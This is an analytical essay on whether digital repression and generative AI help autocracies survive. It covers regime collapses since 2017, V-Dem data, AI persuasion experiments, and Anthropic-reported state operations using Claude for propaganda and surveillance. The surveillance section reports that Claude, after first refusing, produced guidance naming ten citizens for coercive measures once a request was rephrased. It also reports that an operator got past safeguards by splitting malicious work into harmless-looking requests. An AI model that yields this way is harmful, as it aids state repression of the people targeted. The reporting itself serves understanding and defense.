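Sheikh Hasina had ruled Bangladesh since 2009. Her government's National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre could intercept calls and internet traffic. When students protested in July 2024 against a quota system for government jobs, her government responded with force and, on July 18, cut off the internet almost completely for about five days, and mobile data for longer. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the crackdown. The protests grew anyway and turned from job quotas to Hasina herself. On August 5 she fled to India as crowds marched on the capital.

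The army decided the outcome. In *Why South Asia's Regimes Keep Falling*, Staniland (2025) notes that the police and internal security forces had carried out the crackdown, which left the military as one of the few institutions people considered neutral. As Hasina lost control, the generals became the key decision-makers and helped negotiate the transition. Surveillance can identify protesters, but that is of little use to a ruler once soldiers refuse to shoot them. The movement was also decentralized, so arresting its leaders might not have stopped it.

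Syrian rebels launched an offensive in late November 2024 and took Damascus on December 8, ending Bashar al-Assad's 24-year rule. Few outsiders had thought he was in danger, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima, and his allies Russia and Iran were too weak to save him. Internet monitoring may have helped Assad's forces choose whom to kill, but it could not hold off the rebels once his own troops stopped fighting.

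### Nepal and Hungary

Nepal is one of two other governments that often appear in the same list, though whether they belong there depends on the dataset. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classes Nepal as an electoral democracy. By that classification, the fall of its government in September 2025 was not the collapse of an autocracy. The case is still awkward for the claim that digital repression lowers protest, because the demonstrations began after the government banned major social media platforms. Young people were already angry about corruption and poverty, and the ban prompted them to act at once. Police fired on the crowd, the prime minister resigned, and more than seventy people died in the unrest.

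V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that its multiparty elections fell short of free and fair. Freedom House called it "partly free". Viktor Orbán had redrawn the electoral districts so heavily that the opposition needed to win the popular vote by about six points to get a majority in parliament, according to an estimate by *The Economist* cited in Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026). He still lost the April 2026 election. By V-Dem's classification, this was an autocracy that ended by election, but many political scientists would say that Hungary had remained a democracy, if a badly damaged one.

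### How autocracies have ended since 2017

The essay attributed 23 percent of regime collapses after 2000 to protest and nine percent to coups. Extending those figures properly would require the same rules for what counts as a regime and what ended it. As a rougher check, the table below lists clear cases since 2017 in which a government that V-Dem classed as an autocracy lost power. It isn't a complete count, and V-Dem defines autocracy differently from the essay's data.

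| How it ended | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Malaysia and the Maldives (2018), Zambia (2021), Mauritius (2024), Hungary (2026) | 5 |
| Protest | Armenia (2018), Bangladesh (2024) | 2 |
| Protest followed by a coup | Sudan (2019) | 1 |
| Coup | Guinea (2021), Gabon (2023) | 2 |
| Armed defeat | Afghanistan (2021), Syria (2024) | 2 |

Mauritius is a doubtful entry because V-Dem put it just below the threshold for democracy only in 2023. Without it, elections are still the most common way these governments fell, as they were between 2000 and 2017. Protests and coups are tied, and Sudan could be counted under either. Percentages would be misleading with so few cases, since one or two omissions could change the order. But the list doesn't suggest that protests have kept the wide lead over coups that the essay reported.

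Coups have become more common. Re: Russia counts nine African countries that have had one since 2019. Some of these coups, such as Burkina Faso's in January 2022, overthrew elected governments in countries that V-Dem classed as democracies. They are an important source of new autocracies, but they don't belong in a tally of how autocracies end.

The list also cannot show whether digital repression makes regimes last longer. Assad, Hasina and the governments of Russia and Iran all used it, but only Assad and Hasina fell. Testing whether heavy users fall less often than light ones would require repeating the working paper's collapse estimates with the newer cases, and the original estimates were inconclusive.

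### Whether autocracies have multiplied

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues predicted that the number of autocracies would rise and that fragile democracies would become less democratic. V-Dem's 2026 release lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. V-Dem recalculates its past scores every year, so earlier figures have to come from the same release to be comparable. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), since updated with the 2026 data, gives a peak of 95 democracies in 2016. The other 84 of the 179 countries were autocracies that year, so the number of autocracies rose by eight in nine years.

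An increase of eight is small given the uncertainty in the scores. Nord and colleagues estimate that the true number of autocracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The change within autocracies is clearer. The number of closed autocracies, which do not hold multiparty elections for the national leadership, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. The forecast was right about the direction, but the main change has been that countries that were already autocracies became more autocratic.

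The rise in the share of people living under autocracy looks much more dramatic, from 50 percent in 2005 to 74 percent in 2025. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, accounts for about 18 points of the 74, so three-quarters of the increase depends on how V-Dem classifies India. The Lexical Index, another dataset, still counts it as a democracy. Our World in Data points out that all the other main measures show India becoming less democratic, so the decline is real enough, but whether India is now an autocracy is disputed.

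Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue in a commentary printed with the report that its conclusions overstate the extent of the global decline. They write that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025 in their liberal democracy score, which combines the quality of elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive.

The essay's argument also requires that technology caused some of the rise, and the evidence for that is thin. The governments that Nord and colleagues find moving toward autocracy most often censor the media (32 of 44) and repress civil society (30 of 44), practices that long predate the internet. The four investigators attribute the recent decline in rule by elected officials largely to coups and other seizures of power in the Sahel, Myanmar and Afghanistan, and a coup doesn't require facial recognition.

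The most direct attempt to link the two is *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), the introduction to a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It reports that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. Scores rose in China and Russia but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi say AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor, since it lets security agencies sift through far more material and is getting cheaper. That is plausible, but they don't test it. The higher scores show that governments are censoring and monitoring more, but they could be using older tools, or their leaders could have become more authoritarian for other reasons.

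### Whether open societies are adapting

The essay's most hopeful forecast was that, after a period of cat and mouse, open societies would adapt to the new technology better than dictatorships. The United States is the strongest evidence against it so far. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year drop in American history by V-Dem's measure, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. V-Dem has reclassified the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral one.

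V-Dem attributes the US decline mostly to political causes, above all a Congress that stopped restraining the president, along with pressure on the media. The decline shows a weakness in the forecast, which assumed that the open societies would stay open while they adapted to digital technology. Given its causes, though, the decline isn't evidence that Americans adapted badly. V-Dem also re-scores elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure rests partly on its assessment of the 2024 election.

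Feldstein and Joshi report better news from elsewhere. They write that exposing official corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped to defeat Orbán in Hungary, and that young people in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to rally public anger against their leaders. These are real successes, but the protesters in Egypt and Tunisia used much the same tools in 2011. "The Digital Dictators" forecast that democracies would learn to defend themselves, and three upheavals in countries with weak or damaged democratic institutions are little evidence of whether they have.

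## Generative AI since 2022: propaganda and the monitoring of critics

"The Digital Dictators" came out almost three years before ChatGPT. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues expected automated accounts to crowd out critics, microtargeting to tailor propaganda to individual citizens, and deepfakes to discredit opposition leaders and leave people unsure what was real. They did not mention programs that can write a news article, hold a conversation, or infer a person's politics from posts in a language the police can't read.

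Governments now use generative AI for propaganda and surveillance. Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, but the most useful experiments took place in two democracies, Britain and the United States. Hardly anyone has tested whether AI helps a regime stay in power.

### A Russian site before and after AI

The best-studied case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. For most of that year its operators had copied articles, mainly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and swapped in DC Weekly's name. In September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

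*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the switch to September 20 from notes that the model left in the text and the operators forgot to delete. One note described the article as favoring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Others contained scores for a story's importance, so the operators probably used AI to choose articles as well as rewrite them.

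The researchers collected 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023, or about 650 a week. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months beforehand, on a wider range of topics. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The comparison is rough because the agency made its own memes and fake personas, while DC Weekly reworked other people's articles. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran the site.

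Wack and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by showing articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. Ten articles came from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Reading either kind made people noticeably more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI let the operators produce more propaganda of roughly the same quality, although ten articles from each period may be too few to detect a modest difference.

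DC Weekly's biggest success was helping to spread an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media. The volume of articles on the site probably had little to do with this success. The rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

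### Operations that Anthropic shut down

More recent cases come from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the operations in the table are commercial, and Anthropic did not find that a government had ordered them.

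| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Volume | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, screen captions and voiceover scripts | Unknown share of the outlets' output | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some text went out on air |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily | Radio listeners, number unknown |
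| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, fake personas, posts in several languages | One network used more than 100 channels | Unknown |
| A French advertising firm | Rewriting news for about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little sign of real readers |
| A Turkish firm's election platform in Malaysia | Profiling voters, running fake accounts, rewriting news | About 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities |

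Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. That may be partly because the company closed some accounts before their operators built an audience. Anthropic also cannot track text after it leaves Claude, or see propagandists who run a model on their own computers.

The exceptions were outlets that already had an audience, such as RT and the radio station. The essay's forecast, however, was about rulers and their own citizens. A covert foreign operation has to find readers, whereas a dictatorship usually controls the main television channels and can block the alternatives. The poor reach of fake news sites abroad is therefore a bad guide to what AI propaganda could do at home. But state television had plenty of scriptwriters before 2022, so AI may save a regime money there without attracting more viewers.

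Well-documented cases of AI propaganda aimed at a regime's own people are scarce. The clearest comes from Iran, where a branch of the state's Islamic Propaganda Office ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its content factory, named Catapult, had dozens of activists repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them, then paid to promote the results on Iranian platforms. Anthropic found channels on Eitaa, a domestic messaging app, passing the material on to Persian speakers. There are no figures for how many people saw or believed it.

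Radio Lengo Songo is a mixed case, because its broadcasts favored the Central African government but a Russian-speaking operator directed them. He had Claude write contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. He also had it score their articles and recommend whom to fire. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues had noted that digital tools help Beijing monitor its own officials, and the operator similarly used AI to monitor and discipline the station's propagandists.

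Anthropic's Chinese cases are mostly about surveillance. The closest to a propaganda campaign was a plan to discredit journalists at the *Uyghur Post*, an exile outlet, using bot networks and mass complaints to platforms. There is no evidence that anyone carried it out. Chinese propagandists can also use capable Chinese models, so Anthropic probably sees only a small part of what they do.

### Persuasion and microtargeting

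Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

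Opinion moved by an average of 8.3 percentage points when the researchers told a model simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when they told it to focus on facts and evidence. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

Personalization, however, added only 0.43 points overall, and no method added more than one point. In some versions the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others the researchers also trained it on details such as age, ideology and party. These small effects are strong evidence against the essay's forecast about microtargeting, at least for messages that argue about an issue. The researchers did not test the kind of information a secret police force might hold, such as a person's debts or a brother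 in prison. A government could also use personal data to choose whom to contact, which may matter more than adjusting what it tells them.

The Malaysian platform's operators combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. This is close to the microtargeting that "The Digital Dictators" described. But the operators also wanted a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and Anthropic found no sign that real voters had taken up the material.

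The chatbots were persuasive because they offered so much information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would be less of a drawback for a propaganda ministry than for an honest campaigner.

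A government would not need the most advanced model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o. A government could run a model of that size on its own machines, where no AI company could cut it off.

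It's unclear how far these results apply to dictatorships. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and they could check what they heard in a free press. People who rarely hear the other side might be easier to persuade, and the effect might last longer. But they may also distrust anything that seems to come from the state, and a chatbot that relies on facts can't persuade people who don't believe those facts. Surveys in dictatorships are also hard to interpret because people have good reason to hide what they think.

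Changing someone's view on an issue also falls far short of making them loyal to a ruler. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as opinion. The actions measured included signing petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which is much easier than joining a protest or staying away from one.

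A regime that wanted to persuade people this way would first have to get them to talk to its chatbot. China has an advantage because its citizens already use Chinese chatbots for work and study. Since August 2023, government rules have required the companies that offer them to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that could undermine state power. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues described a different kind of censorship, in which AI sifts and blocks what people have posted. A chatbot can leave something out of its answer to a private question, and the person who asked may never know. Leaving things out is different from persuading, though, and the British experiments tested only models that openly argued a case.

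### Deepfakes

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video of Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms appeared on a hacked Ukrainian news site. He quickly released a video denying it. The fake was crude and fell far short of the essay's definition of deepfakes as forgeries "impossible to distinguish" from real recordings.

The technology has improved a lot since then, and state-linked groups use it. Anthropic found an Iranian operator who had cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and was preparing propaganda for the supreme leader's succession. But most of the forgeries in its cases were of an older kind. The operator in the Central African Republic forged letters from the defense ministry. During the 2026 war, an Iranian official's account attributed false claims to American think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. A lie about a politician can also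 spread widely without a convincing deepfake, as DC Weekly's yacht story did.

Deepfakes, which the essay also treated as a weapon for governments, are just as easy for a government's opponents to use. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family, its rivals in the opposition. It also created AI avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to invent news in favor of the Awami League, the party of the ousted prime minister Sheikh Hasina. His software produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for video streams aimed at rural viewers who read little. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

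Kendall-Taylor and colleagues worried at least as much about people doubting real recordings as about people believing fake ones. If people know that any recording might be fake, a government can dismiss a real video of police shooting at a crowd, even if it has never made a deepfake itself. Cases like these cannot show whether this is happening, because they involve fakes that people made, not real recordings that people stopped believing.

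### Reading what critics write

Generative AI has changed surveillance more visibly than propaganda. A keyword filter can find posts that contain a banned word, but someone still has to read them, translate them if necessary and work out who wrote them. A language model can do much of that reading. In one operation that Anthropic stopped, a commercial surveillance vendor gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets in a similar way and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

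The essay's comparison with the Stasi was about the labor that surveillance requires, and the strongest evidence for it comes from China. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, on targets from Catholic cardinals in Asia to private citizens. Its reports had a standard heading for anything officials could use as leverage over the target. The reports may not all be useful, and outsiders cannot check their quality.

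Operators also used AI for tasks they lacked the skills to do themselves. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters there. He used messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who had money troubles or family still in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that he was a contractor for Chinese state security.

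In Mali, a consultant working for the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on any phone number, and the operator had the warrant requirement removed from this feature. Feldstein and Joshi argue that falling costs are putting such tools within reach of governments with little technical capacity, and the Malian system is a good example because one consultant did the work of an engineering team.

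TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told a reporter that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but was not changing whom governments target. His statement fits the essay's argument about cost, but it doesn't show that governments have become better at spotting trouble in advance.

One case comes close to the "predictive control" that "The Digital Dictators" forecast for China. Local security bodies there were using Claude to help identify people likely to file complaints with the government, so that officials could intercept them first. When a police academy student asked for a report of this kind, Claude refused. He rephrased the request, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. Nobody has published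 anything on how often such judgments are right. Police could have a model review the file of everyone on a long list of suspects, which could ease the problem of false alarms if the model's judgments are reasonably accurate but would otherwise only produce errors faster.

Refusals and bans have slowed some of these operations. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the operator split the work into harmless-looking requests. The Malian system runs on models stored on its own servers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

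In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of Citizen Lab, a digital rights group at the University of Toronto, examine the cases that cross borders. They value Anthropic's account because earlier warnings were mostly based on what AI could do, with few real cases as evidence. They recommend that AI companies look for requests that combine social media monitoring, location tracking and guesses about a person's politics, since requests that serve repression rarely contain obvious keywords. A summary of their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), lists its cautions: the cases are only what one company could detect in a short period, some attributions are uncertain, and nothing shows that the surveillance led to physical attacks.

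### Effects on a regime's survival

No study seems to have compared regimes that use generative AI heavily with regimes that don't. Such a study would be hard to do well so soon, because few dictatorships fall in any given year and these tools have been in wide use only since 2022.

Monitoring exiles could plausibly benefit a regime, because they can publish what happens at home even when they can't protest there. Chinese security bodies used Claude to help track accounts including "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which collects protest footage and censored news from inside China and publishes it abroad. In earlier interviews with the Citizen Lab researchers, exiles said digital threats had led them to censor themselves and withdraw from activism. If cheaper surveillance lets a government threaten many more exiles, people at home may hear less about protests in other cities. So far there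 is evidence that threats silence exiles, but nobody has shown that their silence led to fewer protests.
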